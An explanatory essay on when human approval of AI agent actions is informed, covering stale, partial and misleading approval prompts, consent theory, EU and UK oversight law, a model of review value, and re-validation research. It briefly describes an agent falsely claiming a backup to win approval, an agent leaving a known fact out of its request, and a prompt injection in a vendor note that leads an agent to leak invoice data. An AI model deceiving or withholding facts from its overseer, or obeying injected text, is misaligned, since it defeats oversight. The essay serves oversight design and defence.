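# Whether human approval of AI actions is meaningful when overseers see outdated or partial information

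## What does a person see when an AI agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Some of those steps are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person for approval before taking them. This request is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the overseer, who is often the user who set the task.

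Overseers usually decide from the display, meaning everything the interface shows them: the state of the system, the plan, the pending action, the agent's reasons and its reports of earlier steps. They rarely inspect what the action will affect, because opening every database, mailbox and web page before each approval would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The display can differ from the live state, which is the condition of the files, accounts, web pages or machines when the action runs. When it does, an overseer who clicks "Yes" may be agreeing to something other than what happens.

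### The loop and the pause

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A program combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to a language model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

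The AI company Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and finds that they pass. Then it writes a one-line report. At each turn, the agent chooses a tool call, makes it and observes the result, which is whatever text the tool returned.

The model only produces text, and the software around it carries out the actions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this software the harness, to distinguish it from the model and from the environment that the actions change. Approval is possible because the harness can hold a call back. In the sequence that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes, the harness records an interruption instead of running the tool, passes the pending call to the application, waits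 for a decision and then resumes the same run. The overseer doesn't have to answer quickly, because a developer can store the paused run and continue it whenever the decision arrives. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, the developer stores a snapshot that is later passed back into the program. The snapshot preserves the state of the run, but the database or mailbox keeps changing in the meantime, and resuming the run does not by itself make the agent check it again.

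Only some of an agent's actions reach a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual filter: rules block some actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to the overseer. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, runs most read-only commands, such as listing a folder or searching a file, without asking for approval. The overseer therefore typically gets a request to change something without having watched the agent do the reading that led up to it. In recent versions, interactive sessions normally start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. A user who wants to approve each consequential action can choose Manual mode, or write rules that require approval for particular commands.

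### What is on the screen

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a short approval prompt. Anthropic's example contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test), a notice that the command requires approval, and the question whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of this form, yes with a switch to auto mode, or no.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a model's request to use the shell contains a command and a description in separate fields, both written by the model. Anthropic states that if the overseer approves the request and the application passes it through unchanged, the tool runs exactly as the model requested. What happens therefore depends on the command, since the description only explains it and is never executed.

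An overseer can learn very little even from seeing the exact command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents and file systems, notes that prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some prompts show even less. In the sample code of OpenAI's guide, a customer-support agent asks to cancel order 123, but the approval line the program prints includes only the tool's name, not the order number. This is a teaching example, and developers would presumably add the number, but they have to do so themselves.

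*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a fuller design, with a plain-language summary, a colour showing how reversible the action is, a button for changing the action before approving it, an expandable panel with reasons and earlier steps, and a notice of what happens if nobody answers. Other interfaces show a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, a research interface that shows the trace beside a live view of the agent's browser and a series of screenshots. The reasons an agent gives for an action, in full or in summary, are called its rationale.

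Claude Code's approval prompt lets the overseer attach a comment to the answer. If the answer is yes, Claude Code runs the action first and passes the comment to the model afterwards, so a conditional approval such as "Yes, provided nobody is using it" has the effect of a plain yes.

### Plans, actions and finished results

An overseer can see different things depending on when they give approval. Magentic-UI lets users edit and accept a plan before it starts, approve irreversible actions as they come up, and check the final answer at the end.

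Users approve a plan before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores, writes a proposal and normally makes no edits until the user accepts it. The user can then choose to review each edit or let auto mode take over. With auto mode, the plan may be the last thing the user examines before the work is done. When a user approves a sensible-sounding plan such as "find unused databases and delete them", nobody yet knows which databases the agent will count as unused.

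When an agent asks for approval of a single action, the request names the specific target, such as a database to delete, but usually leaves out the context. Zhu and Cai note that the request can also come after the meaningful decision has been made. By the time an agent asks to delete a particular database because it is "unused", it has already decided what "unused" means and which evidence counts.

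An overseer who reviews a finished result judges what has already happened. This works well for code because a coding agent can work on an isolated copy and return its changes as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new text, which a programmer can reject with little loss. But if the agent has deleted a database, the database can't be restored unless someone kept a copy.

### A database that looks unused

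In an invented case, a user asks an agent to cut a company's storage costs. At 09:00 the agent reads that a database has had no writes (new or changed records) for 30 days. No service is using it at that time. At 09:02, while the overseer is in a meeting, the agent asks for permission to delete the database.

| Time | Live state | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | No writes for 30 days, no service connected | No prompt yet |
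| 09:02 | The same | "Delete unused database. No writes for 30 days." |
| 10:10 | A colleague connects a live service | The same prompt |
| 10:30 | The service depends on the database | The same prompt, and the overseer approves |

The agent reported what it found, and the overseer read the whole prompt. Approving at 10:30 still takes down a working service, though it would have been harmless at 09:03.

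### One fact, five stages

In this case, the overseer needs to know whether anything depends on the database. The agent has to observe this in the live system and include it in its account, the display has to show it, and the overseer has to believe it. The information can be lost or changed at any of these steps.

An observation covers only what the agent's tool returned. The agent in the example looked up writes, but a service that only reads from a database leaves none. The conclusion "unused" happened to be right at 09:00, but the lack of writes didn't prove it. Harnesses also shorten what tools return. Anthropic advises developers to cut very large command outputs before the model receives them, and its sample code sets the limit at 100 lines. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an agent's view of a browser page can be out of date and that a failed action may leave no clear sign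 of failure. The agent can also mishandle an observation it did make. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, has separate labels for acting on a stale state and for forgetting a fact.

The agent's account is everything it writes about what it observed and did, including its descriptions, plans, rationales and reports. In its account, the agent turned "no writes for 30 days" into "unused". In long sessions, the account may rest on material that the harness has already condensed. Codex replaces an overlong conversation with a shorter stand-in. Anthropic's version replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the session. An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, and get back only the subagent's final response. If the subagent saw a warning but left it out of that response,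 the main agent can't include it in its account.

The interface then selects what to show from the account and the harness's records. It may show the description without the command, fold the earlier steps into a closed panel, or keep an old screenshot on view. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Midway, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a person shown only this request would not see the reason to refuse it, which is that the agent copied the invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

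Finally, the overseer may believe something different from what even a perfect display shows. The prompt in the example doesn't show when writes were last checked, and most people would take "no writes for 30 days" to mean the 30 days up to now. They might also take "unused" to mean that nobody needs the data, which is a different claim.

### Stale, partial and misleading displays

A stale display shows information that was accurate when the system captured it but no longer matches the live state. The error can arise at the first step, between live state and observation, when the state changes after the agent checks it. The overseer then sees outdated information even if every later stage copies the observation faithfully. The error can also arise at the display, if the agent has checked again but the interface still shows the earlier reading.

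A partial display is true but omits a fact that bears on the decision. Suppose that no colleague connects anything at 10:10, but the database holds the only backup of another system's records. The prompt is the same as before, and every word of it is correct. The omission could have happened at any of three stages, and each needs a different fix. If the agent never checked for backups, its checks need fixing, because a better screen cannot show what nobody looked up. If the agent read about the backup but left it out of its request, the request needs fixing. If the request mentioned the backup but the interface cut the text after one line, the interface needs fixing.

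A misleading display gives the overseer reason to believe something false, whether through error, design or deception. In this variant, the prompt includes the sentence "I have made a backup", but there is no backup. The false claim most likely came from the agent. The backup command may have failed without a clear sign, leading the agent to assume it had worked, or the model may have produced the sentence because it makes approval more likely. The interface could also be the source, for instance if it shows a green tick when a backup starts, even if the backup never finishes. The overseer cannot tell from the screen which of these happened.

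The categories overlap, so a single prompt can have more than one fault. A stale prompt that omits the time of its reading is also misleading, because the overseer may assume the reading is current. With "as of 09:00" added, the prompt would be stale but not misleading. The terms are most useful for locating a fault.

### A fact the screen lacks and a fact the overseer misses

In the backup variant, an overseer who approves may have read the prompt carefully, but the prompt left out the crucial fact. The overseer's only protection was to refuse, ask a question or look elsewhere. Now suppose that the prompt did include the line "contains the only backup of another system", and the overseer approved in two seconds without reading that far. The loss is the same, but this time the overseer missed a fact that was on the screen. Adding information helps when the line is missing, but it may do nothing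 for the hurried reader, or make matters worse by giving that reader more to skip.

The border between the two is not always sharp. In the example of the auditor's file, Hossain and colleagues observe that a complete log of events, shown in place of the bare prompt, would contain the evidence, since one entry records that the agent selected raw rows. But the reader would have to connect that entry with the file and with the user's original restriction. It seems right to count this as a fact displayed and missed, because nothing more needs to be shown on the screen. Still, it would be unfair to blame only the reader when the layout left them so much to work out.

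A case from Magentic-UI shows both failures at once. According to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and the overseer believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The overseer could have checked the count in the browser through the same interface, whereas the overseer of the database had no second source. If the database prompt had shown when the reading was taken, that person could have noticed that it was 90 minutes old, but still would not have seen anything about the service connected at 10:10.

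## What would make an approval informed?

Medical ethics has a well-developed account of when consent is valid, because doctors and researchers constantly ask permission from people who know less than they do. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, start from five widely accepted elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. They think the list makes a poor definition, because a physician who needs an operation may already know all about it and can then give informed consent without any disclosure. Disclosure matters because it is how people usually come to understand what they are consenting to.

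Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) defines informed consent as intentionally authorising a procedure, with substantial understanding and largely free of control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has assented to treatment but not authorised it, because they haven't used any authority of their own. Someone who authorises an act takes responsibility for it and gives another party the right to carry it out, and has to understand that they are doing both. The book therefore separates understanding *that* one is authorising from understanding *what* one is authorising. An overseer who clicks "Yes" on the twentieth prompt of the morning just to dismiss it may not realise that they are authorising anything, whatever the prompt contains.

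Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this sense of informed consent from an institutional one, in which consent is valid if it satisfies the rules in force. They imagine a 19-year-old who donates a kidney to her twin after long thought and detailed talks with the surgeons. Her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21, so her fully informed decision has no legal effect. More often, consent satisfies the rules without being informed. Health professionals, for example, speak of "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. A log entry reading "approved by user, 10:30" is evidence of consent only in the institutional sense.

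An authorisation can also be broad or narrow. Claude Code's option to approve a command and all later commands of the same form is broad, and an overseer who picks it needs to understand the full range of commands it allows. Payment rules that tie an approval to one amount and one payee make the authorisation very narrow.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient consents to what happens to their own body, whereas an overseer often approves changes to things that other people depend on. For example, the colleague who connected a service to the database at 10:10 had not consented to anything. An AI agent also probably does not owe anyone duties that consent could waive, though its developer and the company that deploys it certainly do. Consent theory helps explain what a person has to know, but it is less useful for deciding who has wronged whom.

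### Which act, and in what circumstances

Suppose the approval prompt names the database "archive-2", but the command deletes "archive-12". The overseer is then mistaken about which act they are approving. The overseer at 10:30 made a different mistake. They knew which database would be permanently deleted, but they were wrong about its circumstances, because a live service now depended on it.

Dougherty (2020) gives the philosophical version of this distinction in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. Valid consent might require a person to understand a rudimentary description of the act, and it might also require them to understand its context (its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives). Some philosophers require both. Others require only the rudimentary description, and hold that a doctor who takes reasonable steps to disclose the rest has done enough even if the patient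 doesn't understand it.

Dougherty is unsure about the description condition, since people seem able to consent to a surprise. A user who tells an agent to free up storage however it likes has done something similar. Dougherty is firmer about context, where he argues that consent can fail in two independent ways. Consent fails if it results from the other party's breach of a duty to disclose, as when a surgeon doesn't mention that removing the prostate will cause sterility. It also fails if it results from the person not being in a good enough position to decide, even if the other party could not have helped. An agent that reads about a backup and leaves it out of its request resembles the surgeon. The service connected at 10:10 is closer to the second case, because the agent had nothing to conceal. But a developer who lets a request wait for 90 minutes without rechecking the database may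 still have neglected a duty.

In both cases, missing knowledge invalidates an approval only if the approval resulted from it. If the company had to delete the database that day regardless of what depended on it, the omission was careless, but the approval stands because the overseer would have given it anyway. A fact is therefore material if knowing it would have changed the overseer's answer. The false statement "I have made a backup" also invalidates an approval if the overseer relied on it. Whether the agent made the statement through error or deception matters for blame and for repair, but the overseer was equally ignorant either way.

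The two mistakes need different remedies. Binding, a technical guarantee that only the exact action shown and approved can run, prevents the mistake involving "archive-2" and "archive-12". It doesn't help the overseer at 10:30, because the deletion that runs would be exactly the one they approved.

### What an overseer needs besides information

Research on human oversight adds some practical conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

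- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

Epistemic access includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, how one could intervene and what effect that would have. Someone can be ignorant of a good deal and still know enough to avert the risk, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

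A well-informed overseer can still fail if the other conditions aren't met. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The conditional yes in Claude Code is close to a pseudo-option, because the agent receives the condition only after the action has run. Self-control can fail when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Intentions suffer when one person holds two roles. For example, an overseer who set the task usually wants it finished. This double role of user and overseer is central to the criticism of present-day agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

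A standard for agents follows from the two literatures. An approval is informed when the overseer understands which action will run, has accurate information about every circumstance that would change their decision, and can stop the action by refusing. The approval must also cover only that action. The information must still be accurate when the action runs. This requirement seldom causes difficulty in medical consent, because a patient's condition doesn't usually change in the hour between the signature and the operation.

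### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, "correctly interpret" its output, disregard or reverse that output, bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

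The duty does not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, amendments have moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028. An agent that tidies a company's storage would probably fall outside both groups.

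Article 14 contains no rule on how recent or complete an overseer's information must be. An overseer can interpret an output correctly even when it rests on a reading 90 minutes old. Sterz and colleagues found that the article's list covers the system's output but never mentions its input. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, an analysis of the overreliance clause, criticises the focus on providers for neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. A court might read the word "effectively" as requiring up-to-date information, but none can have applied the article to a high-risk system while the duty is still pending. The article comes closest to requiring independent evidence in its rule on remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

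Data protection law needs a test of human involvement because it restricts significant decisions about people that machines make alone. Without such a test, companies could avoid the restriction by having a person click to approve each decision. EU regulators ruled this out in their guidelines on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* reports that employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles do not count as human involvement, and that oversight must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

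The United Kingdom has put a similar idea into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may settle particular cases by regulation. The test is easier to meet for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them, so an approval prompt that showed no information would pass.

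The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail in a draft that was open for consultation until 29 May (ICO, 2026). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) calls for a reviewer who can influence the outcome, has discretion to alter it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". The reviewer must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The review must also happen before the decision takes effect, while it can still be changed.

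That sets a deadline for the review but doesn't limit the age of the data. If this test covered the database, an overseer who carefully weighed the 09:00 reading at 10:30 would meet the condition about data, because the agent based its proposal on that reading. European guidance comes closer to requiring complete data when someone contests a fully automated decision. The reviewer should then make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", as the ICO quotes it, including anything the affected person adds.

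### What review is worth

Whether a review does any good depends on which proposals the overseer refuses. Suppose that a share *h* of an agent's proposals is harmful. A harmful action that runs costs *L*, a harmless one that runs brings a benefit *B*, and a refused one brings nothing. Approving everything then yields (1 − h)B − hL per proposal. Now add an overseer with a catch rate *c*, the share of harmful proposals they refuse, and a false refusal rate *r*, the share of harmless proposals they refuse. The yield becomes (1 − h)(1 − r)B − h(1 − c)L. Subtracting one from the other gives the value that review adds:

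**hLc − (1 − h)Br**

The left-hand term is the harm avoided, and the right-hand term is the useful work lost. If h = 1%, L = 50 and B = 1, approving everything is worth 0.49 per proposal, and review adds 0.5c − 0.99r. For review to break even, the overseer has to refuse harmful proposals at almost twice the rate of harmless ones.

| Overseer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Value added per proposal |
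|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | −0.245 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | −0.49 |
| Catches most harm, with some false refusals | 80% | 10% | 0.301 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

These rates are illustrative, and real ones come from experiments on how often people notice faults. The formula leaves out the overseer's time. If the time for each review were valued at more than 0.5, even an overseer who made no mistakes would not be worth having at these stakes. Since *L* is an average, an overseer who catches only the small harms prevents less harm than you would expect from the catch rate.

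### The limit set by the screen

An overseer who knows only what the screen shows cannot choose *c* and *r* freely. Let P(s) be the probability that a harmful proposal produces screen *s*, and Q(s) the probability that a harmless one does. All the overseer can do is refuse each screen with some probability d(s) between 0 and 1. The catch rate is then the sum of d(s)P(s) over all screens, the false refusal rate is the sum of d(s)Q(s), and so

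**c − r = Σ d(s)[P(s) − Q(s)]**

An overseer maximizes c − r by always refusing the screens that harmful proposals produce more often than harmless ones, and never refusing the others. The largest possible value is the sum of P(s) − Q(s) over the screens where that difference is positive, which statisticians call the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 1 if no screen ever appears for both kinds of proposal, and 0 if both kinds produce every screen equally often.

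If the distance is 0, then c = r, and neither rereading the prompt nor expertise changes that. At the stakes above, review then adds 0.5c − 0.99c, which is negative if the overseer refuses anything, so the overseer does best by approving everything. If the loss from harm were above 99, the best policy would be to refuse everything, and the overseer's judgement of individual requests would still add nothing.

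Suppose the screen shows a warning, "other systems may use this database", for 60% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones. The distance is 0.55. An overseer who refuses whenever the warning appears reaches that limit and adds about 0.25 per proposal. An overseer who follows the same rule but reads only a random half of the prompts, approving the rest unread, has a catch rate of 30% and a false refusal rate of 2.5%. Their c − r is 0.275, half the limit. The shortfall from 1 to 0.55 comes from information missing from the screen, which the overseer can't recover by being more careful. The further drop to 0.275 comes from the prompts the overseer didn't read.

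Only about 11% of the requests with a warning are harmful in this example, so most of the refusals are false alarms. They are still correct, because with L = 50 and B = 1, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. This threshold also makes the test for material facts more precise: a fact is material if it moves the chance of harm across it.

Showing on the database prompt when the reading was taken would increase the distance if requests based on old readings are harmful more often than those based on fresh ones. An old reading would then be a reason to refuse or to ask for another check.

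The bound does not hold for an overseer who has other sources of information. An overseer who remembers a colleague mentioning a new service, or who opens the list of current connections, has evidence that isn't on the screen, and *s* would have to include it. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point when they write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

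### Approval without information

There are reasons to ask for approval even when the overseer can't tell good requests from bad. An approval prompt leaves a record of who said yes, and a company may want a named person to answer for what its agents do. Faden and Beauchamp hold that whoever authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to have to explain their decisions may also pay closer attention. Pausing the agent also gives other people and monitoring software time to detect a fault.

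The argument from delay is the weaker of these, because in the database case the pause made the harm possible. Where delay does help, a timer can provide it without anyone having to pretend to judge the request.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By this standard, an overseer whose screen lacked the decisive fact did not know enough to be morally responsible for the loss, even if they approved the action and company rules blame them for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

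Someone who approves an action without knowing the relevant facts seems answerable for doing so if they could tell that they lacked those facts. The overseer at 10:30 is a mixed case because they knew they had been in a meeting and might have wondered how old the reading was, but nothing on the prompt pointed to a new service.

A prompt also doesn't reliably make overseers feel the responsibility that is supposed to sharpen their attention. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Accountability can even weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it if they think they lack a good explanation.

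Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world in his critique of policies that require human oversight. As Sterz and colleagues report, he objected that evidence is lacking that people can do what such policies expect of them, so the requirement may mainly legitimise flawed systems. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on their oversight. Sterz and colleagues think the record is more mixed, since human operators have caught machine errors in some studies, and they warn against dismissing oversight before settling what would make it effective. Under Green's demand, a company that wants to count approval prompts as a safeguard would have to show that its overseers, looking at the screens they actually get, refuse harmful requests sufficiently more often than harmless ones.

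## How does a display go out of date before the action runs?

The prompt about the unused database was accurate at 09:02 and wrong at 10:30, although its wording had not changed. Security engineers call this kind of fault time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). A program checks a fact and acts on it later, but the fact changes in between. In the textbook example, a program confirms that a file name leads to a harmless file, then opens whatever the name leads to a moment later, which may be a different file.

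The time of check for an approval prompt is when the agent's tool took its reading, because neither displaying the prompt nor clicking "Yes" updates the information. Between 09:00 and 10:30, the model composed its request, the prompt waited until the overseer came back from a meeting and read it, and the harness started the deletion. A colleague could have connected a service at any stage.

### Seconds of computing, hours of waiting

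The agent accounts for only a short part of the delay. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts one step of model reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds for agents that operate a web browser.

Human review can lengthen the time between display and action. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examines 20 deployed systems in detail, 7 of which involve human review with relaxed timing, and reports that some agents batch their requests hourly or overnight. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses and found that four wait for the person with no time limit. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent, requires sessions to survive "arbitrary approval delays".

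*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the system saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment, then resumes from that point once someone approves. This rules out the mix-up between "archive-2" and "archive-12". As with the stored runs in OpenAI's software, a long wait loses no work, but the saved information isn't kept up to date. The listed steps don't include rechecking the live state, so a risk assessment made at 09:02 would be restored unchanged at 10:30.

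### How likely is a change during the wait?

Suppose that relevant changes, meaning those that would make the action harmful, arrive independently of one another at an average rate λ. Cut a delay *d* into *n* short slices. Each slice contains a change with a probability of about λd/n, so all of them stay quiet with probability (1 − λd/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λd). The chance of at least one relevant change during the delay is therefore

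**1 − exp(−λd)**

With one relevant change per eight hours on average, the formula gives these figures:

| Delay between reading and action | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds (one step of model reasoning) | 0.03% |
| 2 minutes (a prompt answered at once) | 0.4% |
| 90 minutes (the overseer in a meeting) | 17% |
| 8 hours | 63% |
| 16 hours (a prompt left overnight) | 86% |

The overseer ran about 40 times the risk by answering at 10:30 instead of 09:02. Whether 17% is too much depends on the stakes. With the earlier threshold of 1 in 51 and this rate of change, the overseer should refuse a request once nine and a half minutes have passed since the agent checked it, even if it was perfectly safe at the time.

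The formula assumes a constant rate, but real rates vary. Colleagues connect services mostly during working hours, so the overnight figure is probably too high for a database in a quiet office. Replacing λd with the number of relevant changes expected during that specific period corrects for this. Changes also cluster, and if they arrive in bursts of five with the same long-run average, a 90-minute wait has only about a 4% chance of including a burst.

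Approval requests are least independent when several agents share a resource. If a record has two backup copies, two agents might each ask to delete one because the other exists. Both prompts are accurate when they appear, but an overseer who approves both within a minute destroys both copies. The waiting time hardly matters, because approving one request makes the other prompt out of date. An overseer who clears the queue in one sitting is almost certain to approve both.

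The formula also treats every change as permanent, though some conditions fail and later hold again. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) used five simulated systems that adjust their own settings as conditions shift to test whether the same check on the same proposed action would give the same verdict some steps later. In a simulated online marketplace, the verdict had changed for 16.5% of actions after one step and for 32.7% after eight. If changes were independent and permanent, a rate of 16.5% per step would have produced 76% after eight steps. In a simulated sensor network, the share was near 48% after one step and barely moved afterwards. A likely reason is that verdicts flip back, although the curves alone cannot confirm it.

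If a condition holds at first, breaks at rate λ and mends at rate μ, the chance that it is broken after a delay *d* is λ/(λ+μ) × [1 − exp(−(λ+μ)d)]. For services that connect once in eight hours and disconnect after two hours on average, this gives 12% after 90 minutes and never rises above 20%. A display's age is therefore a useful warning, but an overseer needs some idea of how the particular system behaves to judge how much that age matters. Shraga and colleagues found that between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially acceptable actions had become unacceptable after eight steps, depending on the system. The duration of a step also differs between simulators.

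### Two studies of the gap in agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. They started with 97 tasks and dropped those about hidden malicious instructions and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They labelled 56 of these by hand as vulnerable, meaning that one call reads some state and a later call relies on it staying the same. This shows that most ordinary multi-step tasks have a gap between calls in which the state could change, but the count doesn't measure how often it does.

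Using the model GPT-4o, they tried three remedies:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage check-then-act plans barely helped. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **An automatic detector**, which looked for risky pairs of tool calls, caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the plans the agent actually made. It saw only the descriptions of the tools, without the user's request.
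- **Fusing two calls into one** cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks, because the model no longer had to think in between.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three tasks out of 66. The 12% seems low given the 55 vulnerable plans found by hand, and it may be an undercount because the combined setup relied on the weak detector.

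The browser study by Jiang and colleagues tested how agents respond when a page changes. They wrote nine test pages whose content changes on a fixed schedule and added five real websites, including two shopping sites with rotating promotions and two pages with live prices. In one case, the user says to buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. All ten open-source agents relied on the old price and bought the ticket. Seven of the agents, which click at screen coordinates, failed in all 14 cases. The other three select page elements by their identity, so they handled moving buttons and pop-ups correctly, but they failed whenever a value changed or a code expired.

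The test pages were built to change at a bad moment, so these results don't measure how often real pages do. Some of the criteria were also strict. For example, an agent failed if it reported a share price a few seconds old. The study still shows that these agents didn't routinely check the page again.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. It records changes to the page's text, structure and layout while the model is planning, and the harness checks this record just before acting. If the record shows any change, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise the action goes ahead. They ran each case ten times, and the monitor reduced the share of cases with at least one failure from 100% to 0%. A written warning telling the model to watch for page updates had no effect. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13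 seconds between the check and the action.

The monitor's main drawback is that it can stop the agent over changes unrelated to the task, such as advertisements that constantly refresh. The 0% figure counts cancelled actions as successes, so it doesn't show how many tasks the guarded agent finished. Neither study had the agent wait for a person's approval, which is when the gap between display and action grows from seconds to hours.

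### Checking again before the action runs

Re-validation extends the same idea to approvals. After the overseer approves a call, the harness holds it, reads the live state again, and compares that with the state the approval prompt was based on. It runs the call only if nothing relevant has changed. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, makes this kind of check part of approval itself. The system records the human's approval as a new fact and then evaluates the action again against the current rules and state, so approval alone does not release the action.

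In the database case, a check at 10:30 would have found the new service if it had looked for both reads and writes. If the harness repeats only the agent's query about writes, and the new service only reads, the database passes again and the deletion goes ahead.

In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) store each approval with the facts it was based on. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. Because the amount is one of the stored facts, the revision cancels the permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The system also checks the permission again at the moment of payment. Even if the estimate later returned to $4,800, the old approval would still be void, and the system would need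 to decide again.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals lost their validity after being granted. Their system detected all 15, stopped 14 of the actions in time, and had to compensate for one that was already under way. The number of proposals sent to a human rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. The researchers, two of whom give company addresses, wrote both the cases and the rules, and compared their system with one designed never to recheck an approval. The replay shows that the mechanism works as specified, and they claim no more for it. The mechanism depends on changes being recorded in the system's log. If a colleague connected a service without leaving an entry there, the system would miss the change.

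Re-validation alone leaves the overseer deciding from an old prompt, even if it prevents the damage. A harness could also repeat its reading of the system's state when the overseer opens the request. The overseer who opens it at 10:30 would then see that a service had connected at 10:10, and the information would age only for the minute or so it takes to read and answer.

### Approvals that expire

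A time limit takes less work than a second reading, but it has to start when the first reading is taken. A ten-minute limit starting from the 09:00 reading would have blocked the deletion. Starting it at the overseer's click at 10:30 would have changed nothing, because the deletion followed at once. Shraga and colleagues measure age from the observation for this reason.

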